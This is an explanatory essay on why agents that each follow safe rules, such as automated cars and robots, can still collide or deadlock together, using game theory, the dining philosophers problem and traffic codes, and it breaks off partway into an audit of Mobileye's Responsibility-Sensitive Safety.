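# Why agents that each follow safe rules can still fail to act safely together

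## Two cars at a junction: the encounter as a game

Two cars reach a junction at the same moment, on roads that cross at right angles. There are no lights or signs, and the drivers cannot talk to each other. If one car goes and the other waits, both get through safely, and it makes little difference which goes first. But each driver's right choice depends on the other's. Going is safe only if the other car waits, and if both wait, neither gets through.

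Engineers and economists call this a coordination problem. It arises wherever several agents need the same space or resource and nobody directs them. An agent is anything that chooses its own actions, such as a driver, an automated car, a ship, a warehouse robot or a computer program. The stakes are high on the road. *Conflict-free Cooperation Method for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2021) cites a US federal count of more than 2.8 million intersection-related crashes a year, 44% of all crashes in the country, though that count includes crashes of every cause. Automation makes the problem sharper, because a designer has to decide beforehand what the car will do, and the same program may be driving both cars. Each car can then follow a rule that looks safe, and the two can still collide or get stuck, because the rule doesn't determine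 which of several safe combinations of actions they will take.

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on others' choices, offers an exact way to state the difficulty. At junctions without signals, vehicles must decide between themselves who goes first. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that researchers on automated driving often model this decision as a game.

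### The crossing game

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player in every combination of strategies. Here the players are two cars, A and B. A strategy is a plan for what to do, which in an encounter this short is either to go or to wait. A payoff is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for a player. The cars choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Vidal's *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, an introduction for people who build such agents, gives a similar example in which two robots on a collision course must each hold course or swerve.

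If one car goes while the other waits, the car that goes loses nothing and gets a payoff of 0, while the car that waits loses a few seconds and gets −1. If both wait, each loses that time and still has to cross the junction, so each gets −2. If both go, they collide and each gets −100. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −100, −100 | 0, −1 |
| **A waits** | −1, 0 | −2, −2 |

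This is the crossing game, in which two agents want the same space and at most one can safely go. Game theorists class it as an anti-coordination game, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. The best-known game of that class is chicken, named after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The crossing game differs from chicken in one payoff. A driver in the dare would rather both swerved than swerve alone, but a car at the junction is worse off if both wait than if it waits alone, because when both wait, neither gets through. The table leaves out timing so that the structure of the choice is easier to see. A real car adjusts its speed many times a second, and *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* lists finer models in which two drivers repeatedly choose an acceleration.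 But tables of this kind have been used before; *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) describes earlier work in which vehicles choose between "Stop" and "Go" from their payoff matrices.

A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B goes, A gets −100 by going and −1 by waiting, so it should wait. If B waits, A gets 0 by going and −2 by waiting, so it should go. The same holds for B, since the table is symmetric. Each car's best action depends on what the other does, so neither can work out what to do from its own payoffs alone.

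A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Put differently, every agent is playing a best response to the others. With four combinations, it is easy to check them all:

- A goes, B waits. If A waited instead, it would drop from 0 to −2. If B went instead, it would drop from −1 to −100. Neither gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium.
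- A waits, B goes. The same argument applies with the names exchanged.
- Both wait. Either car would gain by going (from −2 to 0), so this is not an equilibrium.
- Both go. Either car would gain by waiting (from −100 to −1), so neither is this.

The game therefore has two pure equilibria, in which each car takes one action for certain. Both are safe and involve one short delay of the same length, so they differ only in which car waits. CORE Econ's open economics textbook *Coordination games and conflicts of interest* defines a conflict of interest in such games as a case where the players prefer different equilibria. The crossing game has a mild one, since each player would rather be the one that goes. Two drivers who cared only about the sum of their payoffs would still not know which of them should wait, so selfishness isn't the source of the problem.

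The definition of equilibrium lets us check whether a given combination of actions is an equilibrium, but it doesn't give the cars a way to reach one. Where a game has several equilibria, Vidal writes, "we do not know which one will be chosen, if any". The cars may not reach any of them, because A may act on the equilibrium in which A goes while B acts on the one in which B goes. In such a coordination failure, the agents aim at different equilibria, or at none, and end in a combination that is worse for all of them. At the junction, the cars collide if each expects the other to wait, and both stand still if each expects the other to go.

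### The third equilibrium

A car may also choose at random. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and a mixed equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which at least one agent chooses at random. The idea is useful even when no driver does this. If some drivers always go and the rest always wait, a car that meets one of them without knowing which kind it is faces the same odds as if it had met a single driver who chose at random.

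We can find the mixed equilibrium of the crossing game by letting *q* be the probability that B goes and calculating A's expected payoff from each action.

If A goes, it collides with probability *q* and otherwise has a clear run:

−100 × *q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = −100*q*

If A waits, it lets B through with probability *q*, and otherwise both cars stand there:

−1 × *q* − 2 × (1 − *q*) = *q* − 2

A has a reason to choose at random only if the two are equal. If one were higher, A would take that action every time. Setting −100*q* = *q* − 2 gives 101*q* = 2, so *q* = 2/101, or just under 2%. By symmetry A must go with the same probability, or B would not choose at random either. (It is A's payoffs that fix B's probability here, and B's that fix A's: each car's lottery has to leave the other car indifferent.)

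The cars choose independently, so the probabilities multiply. Both go with probability (2/101)², which is about once in 2,550 encounters. Both wait with probability (99/101)², about 96% of the time. In the remaining 4% or so, one goes and the other waits, which is the only desirable outcome. Each car's expected payoff is −100 × 2/101, or about −1.98.

In the mixed equilibrium, a car loses 1.98 on average. This is nearly twice the loss in even the less favoured role of a pure equilibrium, where a car always gives way to a partner that always goes and gets −1. Almost all of the 1.98 comes from both cars waiting, which accounts for about 1.92, while collisions account for about 0.04.

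Lowering the payoff for a crash from −100 to −10,000 makes crashes rarer, but the cars then almost always wait. Each goes with probability 2/10,001, so both go about once in 25 million encounters, and the expected payoff falls to −1.9998. However large the penalty for crashing, increasing it moves this equilibrium towards both cars waiting, not towards the outcome in which one car goes.

Even with repetition, the mixed equilibrium of the simple table is a poor way for two identical cars to settle who goes. Suppose they replay the same lottery every few seconds until at least one moves. That happens in about 4% of rounds, so they wait about 25 rounds on average, and when it does happen, there is a 1% chance that both move. This is only an illustration, since a repeated encounter is a longer game with its own equilibria. Mixed equilibria can be useful in richer models. *Scenario-based Decision-making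 Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* credits work that computes one for the crossing order with improving safety at uncontrolled junctions.

### The passing game

Now suppose the two cars meet head-on on a narrow road. Each can keep to its own right or its own left. If they make the same choice, they pass each other and the payoff is 0, but if they make different choices, they collide and the payoff is −100.

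| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | −100, −100 |
| **A keeps left** | −100, −100 | 0, 0 |

This is the passing game. It too has two pure equilibria, both right and both left. CORE Econ gives the examples of driving on the right in the United States and on the left in Japan. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If B keeps right with probability *r*, A's expected payoff is −100(1 − *r*) from keeping right and −100*r* from keeping left, and these are equal when *r* is one half. If both cars chose sides by tossing a coin, they would collide in half of their encounters.

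The passing game and the crossing game have the same number of equilibria. In the passing game, the cars reach an equilibrium by doing the same thing, while in the crossing game they must do different things. How to design for each situation follows from this difference.

If a manufacturer programs every car it sells to keep right, any two of its cars that meet head-on are in an equilibrium, and neither needs to know anything about the other except that it follows the same rule. No such rule exists for the crossing game. Any rule that gives identical cars in identical positions the same action must make both go, so that they crash, or make both wait, so that neither crosses. Neither combination is an equilibrium.

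Adding a lottery to the shared rule barely helps. If both cars go with the same probability *p*, each can expect −2 + 3*p* − 101*p*². The best value of *p* is 3/202, about 1.5%, which yields −1.978, compared with −2 for always waiting. If something instead picked one car to go and the other to wait, choosing each car to go half the time, the average would be −0.5. Almost all of the possible gain therefore comes from getting the cars to act differently, and two copies of one rule, working from the same information, do that only by luck. They need a tie-breaker, which is anything that assigns different roles to agents in otherwise equal positions, such as a priority rule, a signal, or a random draw whose result both cars can see.

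Learning from experience also has different effects in the two games. If slightly more than half of the cars on a road keep right, keeping right works better than keeping left. Drivers who adjust to what they meet will switch to it, and the road will move towards everyone keeping right without anybody planning it. In the crossing game with interchangeable cars, a choice becomes less attractive as more drivers make it. If more than 2 cars in 101 go, waiting is the better choice, and if fewer do, going is. Trial and error therefore leads back to the mixed equilibrium, unless the drivers find some visible difference between them that can settle who goes and who waits.

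Robots face both games indoors. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for getting robots through doorways, hallways and corridor intersections. A doorway that admits one robot at a time is a crossing game, and two robots meeting head-on in a hallway are in a passing game. According to the survey, robots with identical incentives and information have several equivalent ways to avoid a collision, and they can end up in deadlock or oscillation unless some mechanism breaks the symmetry.

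Exact ties are rare, since one car is usually a little closer or faster. Chandra and colleagues measure the symmetry of an encounter by the angle between the line joining two robots and their relative velocity. The angle is close to zero in a perfectly symmetric contest for one space and grows as the symmetry weakens. A small lead helps only if both agents perceive it and draw the same conclusion from it. If two cars' sensors give conflicting readings of which car is half a metre ahead, the cars still face the crossing game.

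### More than two vehicles

With more than two vehicles, some can go at the same time, and a conflict graph records which. It has a point for each vehicle and a line between every two that cannot go together. Chen and colleagues schedule automated cars at a busy junction near Tsinghua University in Beijing, where paths cross at 24 points and merge at 6. They draw a line between two cars if their paths cross, if they are heading for the same exit lane, or if one is behind the other in the same lane. They also draw a line if one car is so far back that, even at full acceleration, it could not reach the stopping line at the same time as the other.

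The same payoffs apply. Two vehicles are neighbours if a line joins them. A vehicle that goes gets 0 if none of its neighbours goes and −100 if any does. A vehicle that waits gets −1 if at least one neighbour goes and −2 if none does. A vehicle's best response is therefore to go if all its neighbours wait, and to wait otherwise.

In a pure equilibrium of one round, no two neighbours both go, since either would rather have waited. Every waiting vehicle has a neighbour that goes, since otherwise it would gain by going itself. The vehicles that go therefore form a maximal set of non-conflicting vehicles, meaning that no two of them conflict and adding any other vehicle would create a conflict. Conversely, if all the vehicles in such a set go and the rest wait, the result is an equilibrium.

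Graph theorists call these maximal independent sets, and economists reached the same result from a different starting point. *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game* (Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour, 2010) studies a network in which a player acts only if no neighbour does, as when a town builds a library unless a nearby town already has one. *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* (2009) states that the equilibria correspond exactly to maximal independent sets.

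Four cars arrive together, one on each arm of a crossroads. If all four want to drive straight on, the north and south cars do not conflict, and neither do the east and west cars. The conflict graph is a square, and the game has two equilibria. Either the north and south cars go first or the east and west cars do, and the junction clears in two rounds.

If the junction is so small that it holds only one car, all six pairs of cars conflict, and there are four equilibria, in each of which one car goes and the other three wait. The four cars can choose between going and waiting in 16 ways. Four of these are the equilibria, in one all the cars wait, and in the other eleven at least two cars collide. After the first car passes, the remaining three must still go one at a time, so a complete plan is a passing order, and there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of them. In general, *k* vehicles that all conflict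 have *k* equilibria in the first round and *k*! passing orders (*k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*). Eight vehicles have 40,320 passing orders, all of which are safe.

The equilibria of a larger graph need not be equally good. Chen and colleagues work through an example with seven cars, six of them at the front of their lanes. Among those six, car 1 conflicts with nobody, car 2 with cars 3, 4 and 5, and car 3 with cars 2, 5 and 6. This gives three equilibria: cars 1, 2 and 6 go, cars 1, 3 and 4 go, or cars 1, 4, 5 and 6 go. The last lets four cars through and the others only three, but in all three no car can do better by changing only its own action.

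The spread can be much wider. Dall'Asta and colleagues give a random network of 20 points, each with four neighbours, that has 128 equilibria. Two of them have 4 active points, most have 6 or 7, and only one has 8. They note that finding them all required checking about a million combinations. If the points were vehicles and the active ones were those that went, as few as 4 or as many as 8 of the 20 could get through in a round. Real junctions are more regular than random networks, and Chandra and colleagues say that tight encounters usually involve two to four agents, so the example shows what could happen with many vehicles more than what happens at a typical junction.

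### Safety, progress and deadlock

A designer should ask a set of rules to provide both safety, meaning that no collision ever happens, and progress, meaning that every agent eventually gets through. Computer scientists call progress liveness. In the payoff table, when both cars wait, they are safe but make no progress. Waiting is a guaranteed-safe action because it leads to no collision whatever the other car does, but a car that always waits never gets through the junction. According to Chandra and colleagues, roboticists frequently observe that most robots in tight spaces stay still in the interest of safety.

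In a deadlock, every agent waits for another and none moves. Progress can also fail without a deadlock, as when two cars edge forward, brake for each other and edge forward again. A collision shows at once that safety has failed, but experimenters need a time limit to judge that progress has failed, because the cars might move in the next second. *GameChat* (2025), a system in which robots negotiate their way through narrow spaces in ordinary language, defines a deadlock as a situation where no robot can move towards its goal for a few seconds.

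With more than two vehicles, a deadlock can arise even after every pair has settled who goes first. The four cars at the tiny junction form six pairs, and if each pair is settled separately, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible outcomes. Only 24 of them correspond to a passing order. Each of the other 40 contains a ring in which A goes before B, B before C, and C before A. Every pair in the ring has a clear and safe order, but the three cars wait for one another forever.

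Gregoire, Bonnabel and de La Fortelle (2013), in *Robust multirobot coordination using priority encoded homotopic constraints*, make this precise for robots on fixed paths that never reverse. For every pair that could collide, they draw an arrow from the robot that goes first to the robot that goes second, and they prove that a collision-free solution exists if the arrows form no ring. They also give a control rule under which all the robots eventually get through, provided that they start from a state in which braking would keep them clear of one another. Without a ring, there is always some robot that does not have to wait for any other, so it can drive on and leave the junction. The same then holds for the remaining robots until the junction is empty. *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (2014) later shows that the assigned priorities determine the outcome before any robot moves,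 since either they are feasible and all robots that respect them get through, or the system inevitably reaches a deadlock.

Letting the agents move in turn, each responding to the earlier moves, does not by itself remove the problem, because something must still determine who moves first. Hu, Dragotto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Who Plays First?* that the equilibrium of such games, known as Stackelberg games, depends on the order of play, and that the number of possible orders grows factorially with the number of players, just as the number of passing orders does.

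## Test whether rules that are safe one by one are safe together

Whether vehicles collide depends on what each of them does. An engineer who examines one car's rules can show that the car behaves safely under certain assumptions about the traffic around it, but this doesn't show what happens when two such cars meet. To find out, the engineer has to check the rules of all the agents together.

### The joint-safety test

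In any situation, the actions a rule allows its agent form the agent's permitted set. At a junction, "Always wait" allows a car one action. "Go or wait, whichever seems best" allows it two, because the rule excludes neither. The test for a group of agents is to check every combination of one action from each agent's permitted set. The rules are jointly safe in that situation only if every combination is safe, including those that seem unlikely, because the rules don't prevent them.

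The table applies the test to two cars that follow the same rule and see the same thing, so their permitted sets are identical.

| Game | Rule that both cars follow | Combinations allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Go | 1 | Collision |
| Crossing | Go or wait | 4 | One is a collision |
| Crossing | Wait | 1 | Safe, but neither car crosses |
| Passing | Keep left or right, whichever seems clear | 4 | Two are collisions |
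| Passing | Keep right | 1 | Safe, and both cars pass |
| Passing | Keep left | 1 | Safe, and both cars pass |

In the crossing game, waiting is the only shared rule that passes the test, and it ends in deadlock. In the passing game, keeping left and keeping right each pass the test as shared rules, but letting each driver choose a side fails it.

If the two cars can have different permitted sets, each game has nine pairs of sets to check, because each car may be permitted one action, the other or both. Five of the nine pairs pass in the crossing game. In all five, at least one car can only wait, so the other can safely take either action. Only two pairs pass in the passing game. A pair fails if even one car may choose its side, because that car could keep left when the other keeps right.

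The same procedure can reveal a deadlock if it also checks whether somebody moves in every combination. Suppose B must wait and A may either go or wait. The pair is safe, but both agents may still wait. To rule that out, the rules have to make one agent go and the other wait, which leaves only the game's two pure equilibria. Traffic law often imposes only the duty to wait. According to *Four Way Stops*, an advice page for drivers from the Harford County Sheriff's Office in Maryland, state law gives nobody the right of way at a four-way stop and only tells drivers to whom they must yield. Two drivers who obey such a law will not collide, but if the favoured driver hesitates, both stay where they are.

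Permitted sets also depend on what the agents observe. Under the rule "the car that is closer goes first", each car's set depends on its own sensor readings, so the test has to cover every pair of readings that can occur together, including wrong ones. If each car's sensors show it half a metre ahead, both cars go and may collide. A safety margin can prevent this. Suppose each car can misjudge its lead by at most one metre, and goes only if it measures a lead of more than one metre. The true leads of the two cars add up to zero, so the measured leads add up to at most two metres and cannot both exceed one metre. The two cars therefore never both go, but both may wait if they arrive nearly level, so the rule still needs a tie-breaker to prevent deadlock.

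### Two meanings of "individually safe"

An engineer who calls a rule safe may mean that it is safe whatever the other agents do. Waiting at the junction is safe in this sense. If at least one of two cars takes only guaranteed-safe actions, the pair passes the test, because any collision between them would involve that car. But no action is guaranteed safe on the narrow road of the passing game. A car on either side can meet another head-on, and an oncoming car could still hit one that has stopped.

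More often, the engineer means that the rule is safe if the others behave as expected. Going is safe if the other car waits, and keeping right is safe if the other car keeps right. Rules that are safe in this conditional sense can fail together. Suppose two manufacturers each design their cars to go at junctions because they expect other cars to wait. Each company could soundly prove that its car is safe given that assumption, but both assumptions are false when the two cars meet.

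The remedy is to write down, beside the actions each rule permits, what the rule assumes about the other agents. If B's rule permits only actions that A's rule assumes B might take, the pair is safe. Otherwise, A's safety proof does not cover the encounter. Published rule sets such as Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety should be checked this way.

Instructions for human drivers mix the two meanings. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* sets out who goes first, but also warns drivers never to assume that others will give them the right of way. NHTSA's *Right-of-Way Rules*, a teaching sheet from the US federal road safety agency, ends its list with "When in Doubt, Bail Out", which overrides every other rule on it. A driver who follows this advice relies on the expected behaviour while it looks likely and otherwise takes the guaranteed-safe action. That protects the driver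 from somebody who breaks the rules, but it also means two doubtful drivers will both wait.

### What one car can secure alone

A designer who cannot rely on the other car might ask for the best average payoff that a car can secure on its own. Suppose that A goes with probability *p*. If B goes, A can expect

−100*p* − (1 − *p*) = −1 − 99*p*

and if B waits, A can expect

−2(1 − *p*) = −2 + 2*p*

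A can count only on the lower of these two expected payoffs. Raising *p* from zero increases A's expected payoff if B waits and reduces it if B goes, so the lower payoff is highest where the two are equal. That happens at *p* = 1/101, or about 1%, where A's expected payoff is −200/101, or about −1.98, whatever B does.

In the mixed equilibrium, each car goes with probability 2/101 and gets exactly the same average payoff as when both go with probability 1/101. Both going with probability 1/101 is not an equilibrium, because either car would gain by always going. Against a partner that goes with probability 1/101, a car that always goes gets −0.99 on average, while a car that always waits gets −1.99.

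Tennenholtz (2002), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, shows that this match is not a coincidence. He proves that in a large class of games with two players and two actions each, the payoff an agent can guarantee itself equals its payoff in a Nash equilibrium. The best guarantee must require choosing between actions at random, neither player may have an action that is never worse than their other action and sometimes better, and a player's two actions must never give that player the same payoff against a given choice by the opponent. The crossing game meets all these conditions.

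A's guaranteed value and equilibrium value are equal. A's cautious lottery, with probability 1/101, gives A the same payoff whichever action B takes. B's equilibrium lottery, with probability 2/101, gives A the same payoff whichever action A takes. If A uses the cautious lottery while B uses the equilibrium one, A's average payoff is the guaranteed value, because B's choice doesn't affect it. It is also the equilibrium value, because A's choice doesn't affect it either.

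Tennenholtz started from an example that the economist Robert Aumann published in 1985:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

The row player can guarantee an average payoff of 3 by choosing Top three times in four. The game's only equilibrium, in which the row player chooses Top half the time, is also worth 3. A player who takes the guarantee gives up nothing and does not have to rely on the other player to choose sensibly. Tennenholtz therefore recommends such strategies for software agents, since other agents may malfunction or reason badly. Even in small games, though, the best guarantee can be worth less than the equilibrium. In another of his examples, the best guarantee is a fixed action worth 50, while the only equilibrium is worth 52.

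The guarantee is worth much less in the crossing game, because it only matches the worst of the three equilibria. A fair tie-breaker would give a car −0.5 on average, compared with −1.98 for a car that relies on nobody. In the passing game, the best guarantee is only −50, from tossing a coin. Tennenholtz's method does better where a wrong choice does little harm, as when users share two communication lines and the worst outcome is a slow message. He finds that with many users and line speeds that differ by less than a factor of two, an agent can secure about 8/9 of its equilibrium payoff.

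A guaranteed average also does not rule out crashes. If B always goes, the cautious A collides with it once in 101 encounters, and the guarantee still holds because the short delays in the other 100 keep the average at −1.98. As in the mixed equilibrium, a heavier penalty for crashing makes crashes rarer, but no finite penalty rules them out. If collisions must never happen, the designer has to forbid a car to go whenever the other might go.

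### Why identical agents stay tied

Two cars with the same rule and the same information take the same action in a single round of the crossing game. More time does not help them if their rule involves no randomness. Suppose both start in the same state and have the same view of the junction, each from its own side. The program computes the same action for both, and each car sees the other do what it has just done. They are then in the same state again, so this repeats at every step. Memory and messages do not help either. If A offers to let B go first, B makes the same offer at the same moment.

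Computer scientists study this problem through the dining philosophers, a puzzle that Edsger Dijkstra devised about programs that share resources. Some philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. A hungry philosopher needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat and can pick up only one at a time. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that no deterministic program can guarantee that somebody will eventually eat, given these assumptions:

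- All the philosophers run the same program, and they and the chopsticks start in the same state.
- There is no central memory or coordinator that all of them can reach. They do not talk to each other directly, and only the two neighbours of a chopstick have access to it.
- Nothing is known about how fast each philosopher acts. The program has to work even if an opponent, the scheduler, decides whose turn it is.

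The proof constructs a scheduler that lets each philosopher take one step, in order around the table, and then starts another round. At the start of a round all the philosophers are in the same state, so they all do the same thing. If one reaches for the chopstick on her right, they all do, and nobody finds a chopstick that another philosopher has already touched that round. The table is therefore still symmetric when the round ends. If one philosopher held two chopsticks at that point, all of them would, but there are only enough chopsticks for half of them, so nobody ever eats. If the program makes each philosopher pick up the right-hand chopstick and wait for the other, they will all wait forever. If it also makes them put the chopstick back after a while, they will keep picking up and putting back their chopsticks together.

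Francez and Rodeh had published an apparent counterexample, a deterministic solution written in CSP, a language for programs that communicate with each other. Lehmann and Rabin answer that no deterministic system without a central coordinator can run CSP, so the ties are broken by the system underneath the program. If a symmetric rule with no randomness seems to settle every tie, an engineer should check whether something outside the rule is breaking them, such as a radio channel that always delivers one car's message first. The rule will stop working if that outside tie-breaker disappears.

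Lehmann and Rabin's solution is to let the philosophers choose at random. Each hungry philosopher draws left or right with equal probability, waits for that chopstick and picks it up. If the other chopstick is free, she takes it and eats. If not, she puts the first one back and draws again. The probability of deadlock is then zero, even if the scheduler knows the result of every past draw. But Lehmann and Rabin show that a hostile scheduler can still starve all the philosophers but one. Their second program ensures that every hungry philosopher eventually eats, by having neighbours signal that they are hungry and record who ate last.

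The crossing game is closer to mutual exclusion, the problem of ensuring that only one program at a time uses a resource. *Symmetric and economical solutions to the mutual exclusion problem* similarly shows that no symmetric solution can be deterministic, but that solutions that use chance exist, including some for just two programs.

A car designer cannot simply copy these solutions. Lehmann and Rabin assume that two neighbours never take hold of the same chopstick at the same instant, or that the hardware prevents it, so an unlucky draw only delays a philosopher. Two cars can enter an open junction together, so an unlucky draw can cause a crash, which is why the lottery in the crossing game does so badly. The cars can use chance more safely to decide who may try first, before either can reach the other's path, as in random back-off. *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* (Herescu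 and Palamidessi, 2001) shows that Lehmann and Rabin's programs do not work for every arrangement of shared resources, and proposes that the philosophers assign random priorities instead. A proof of progress for one pattern of conflicts may therefore not hold at a junction with a different pattern.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not imply that ties are common. The scheduler in the proof keeps the philosophers in step, while on the road small differences in speed and sensor noise will usually separate two cars. But a rule can create a tie by ignoring those differences. Denning explains in *Who Has the Right of Way?* that in North Carolina a fraction of a second does not decide the right of way. Two cars count as arriving together if the driver on the left should reasonably fear a collision unless the other car passes first, so legal ties are much more common than exactly simultaneous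 arrivals.

### Four cars that each give way to the right

Many traffic codes settle such ties by having the driver on the left yield to the driver on the right. This works well for two cars on crossing roads because the drivers are in different positions and both can see which is which. The permitted sets therefore pass the test.

Now suppose four cars arrive together at a four-way stop, one from each direction. The driver from the south must yield to the eastern car because it is on her right. The eastern car must yield to the northern one, the northern to the western, and the western to the southern. All four drivers are safe and obeying the rule, but each has a car on the right, so each driver's permitted set contains only waiting.

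The ring appears only when all four arms are occupied. If one is empty, the driver who would have yielded to a car there goes first, and the others follow in turn. Testing the rule with two or three cars would therefore reveal no fault. Checking every pair of cars is enough to rule out collisions, because a collision always involves some pair that is not allowed to go together, but it is not enough to ensure that the cars will get through. Gregoire and colleagues' condition for robots on fixed paths is that the arrows from the robot that goes first to the one that goes second must not form a ring. The four cars violate that condition however the two pairs of opposite cars settle their own order.

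The wording of real codes varies on this point. Section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code requires the driver on the left to yield "when two vehicles enter an intersection from different highways at the same time", and uses the same words for junctions with stop signs on every side. Read literally, the rule does not cover four simultaneous arrivals, so any of the drivers may go and the joint-safety test fails. If a court or a programmer instead applied the rule to each pair of neighbours, the result would be the ring, which is safe but deadlocked. Another clause requires drivers to yield to a vehicle that has already entered from a different highway, so the deadlock ends once somebody moves, but the section does not specify who should move first.

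The California DMV's driver handbook leaves out the restriction to two vehicles. It tells drivers who arrive at the same time, including at four-way stops, to give way to the one on their right, so four cars arriving together can each end up waiting for the next. Austria's road traffic code, in *§ 19 StVO 1960*, also gives priority to vehicles from the right without limiting their number. Cars programmed to follow either text literally would obey the law and occasionally block a junction.

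Human drivers get out of the ring informally. The Harford County Sheriff's Office recommends eye contact, patience and courtesy. A column in The Spokesman-Review, a Washington State newspaper, notes that the state's driver guide doesn't cover four cars stopping at nearly the same time. According to the column, drivers who wave each other on often start and stop until one of them loses patience and drives off.

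123fahrschule's *Lernbuch Lektion 5 Grundregel Vorfahrt und Verkehrsregelungen* (2023), a German driving-school textbook, gives a more exact remedy. One of the four drivers has to give up priority by making a clear hand signal to the car on the left. That breaks the ring, since the car on the left no longer has to wait for anybody. But the instruction does not specify which driver should signal. If nobody does, the deadlock continues. If all four do, each releases the car on the left, and all four may go. The drivers therefore still need a tie-breaker to choose who gives way. People usually manage because they move at slightly different moments and watch each other, but four copies of one program might not.

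### Regan's two buttons

Even a rule that tells each agent to do whatever has the best results for everybody, given what the others do, can produce these failures, so they can't be blamed only on the crudeness of traffic rules. Donald Regan, a philosopher and lawyer, showed this in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), which examines act-utilitarianism, the moral theory that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have had better consequences. In his example, two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers measure how good the result is for the world as a whole.

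| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

If both push, each acts rightly, because not pushing would have lowered the result from 10 to 0. If neither pushes, each also acts rightly, because pushing alone would have lowered it from 6 to 0. So both can do what the theory requires and still produce 6 when they could have produced 10. Regan calls the theory indeterminate because knowing that everyone obeyed it isn't enough to infer what they did or how well things turned out. In game-theoretic terms, both outcomes are Nash equilibria of a game in which the players want exactly the same thing.

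Regan considers several arguments that the theory does require both to push. One is that Whiff and Poof are in identical positions and must therefore do the same thing, and that pushing is the better thing for both to do. He answers by changing the numbers so that the result is 3 if both push, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Acting alike now gets them at most 3, but the best possible result requires them to act differently. The changed example has the same structure as the crossing game, with pushing in place of waiting.

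Another suggestion is that each agent should treat the other's choice as a coin toss. This works in the original example, where pushing is worth 5 on average and not pushing is worth 3. Regan changes one number, so that the result is 5 if only Whiff pushes. Whiff now expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so Whiff pushes. Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so Poof does not push. The result is 5, which is worse than either equilibrium. A promise to push does not solve the problem either, because Whiff does best to keep it if Poof does and to break it if Poof breaks it.

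Under Regan's own proposal, co-operative utilitarianism, an agent should first find out who else is willing and able to co-operate, and then play its part in the best plan for that group, taking the behaviour of everyone outside the group as given. Hayward (2023) takes a similar view in *Doing Our Best*, arguing that moral guidance cannot consist only in reacting to what others will do, because that depends partly on what they think they ought to do.

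In the main reply, *What We Together Do* (1988), the philosopher Derek Parfit accepts Regan's description of the case but denies that it reveals a fault. When Whiff asks what he should do, he has to take Poof's act as given, and if Poof does not push, Whiff can do no better than not push. When the question is what the two should do together, neither act is taken as given. We can then say that each acted rightly but together they acted wrongly, just as a group can be strong though each member is weak. On this view, one additional sentence about sets of acts can replace Regan's elaborate theory.

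Parfit adds that the additional sentence is not meant to guide anyone's decisions, because only individuals decide. That seems right for people, but a manufacturer whose program runs in both cars chooses for the pair, and so does a legislature that writes one rule for all drivers. For them, what the two should do together is a practical question, and the joint-safety test is one way to ask it.

Parfit thinks that Whiff and Poof themselves face no practical difficulty. Each can expect the other to aim for the best outcome, because it is the obvious one to coordinate on, so each should push. He admits that this depends on there being a single best outcome. If both pushing and neither pushing were equally good, nothing would favour one over the other, and the two would make the same choice only by luck. The passing game has this form. In the crossing game, too, the two best outcomes have the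 same total payoff, and nothing in the table favours A going first over B going first.

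## Audit a real rule set: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the strongest case for the view that good rules for each car are enough. It comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems then part of Intel. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns five common-sense rules into formulas and gives a proof that no collisions occur if all road users comply, a result it calls "utopia". If the proof is sound, RSS passes the joint-safety test for collisions, even though each car works out only its own response.

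The rule set's designers wanted a proof of safety because they thought test driving could never supply enough evidence. Human driving leads to about one death per million hours, and they expect society to demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, repeated after every software change. Simulation doesn't avoid the problem, because a simulator that predicts accidents well for one driving program may not show how people react to a strange manoeuvre by a different program.

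No rule can keep a car out of every collision. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others in front, behind and on both sides, can do nothing if one of them steers into it. It could avoid such positions only by staying in the car park. RSS therefore promises something narrower, which is that the car will never cause a collision. The idea comes from the duty of care in the law of negligence, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The five rules are:

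- Do not hit anybody from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

For each kind of dangerous situation, RSS defines a proper response, such as braking at a certain rate. A road user is responsible for a collision if it did not respond properly beforehand. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also wanted the rules to allow normal driving, so they reject a reading of the duty of care that would let a car change lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust. Such a car would be careful, but it would block traffic.

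### How much room the car behind needs

Suppose one car follows another and the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind needs a moment to react. It might even be accelerating during that moment, and afterwards it may brake less hard than the car in front. The distance between them is safe if the car behind still stops in time. The smallest safe distance is

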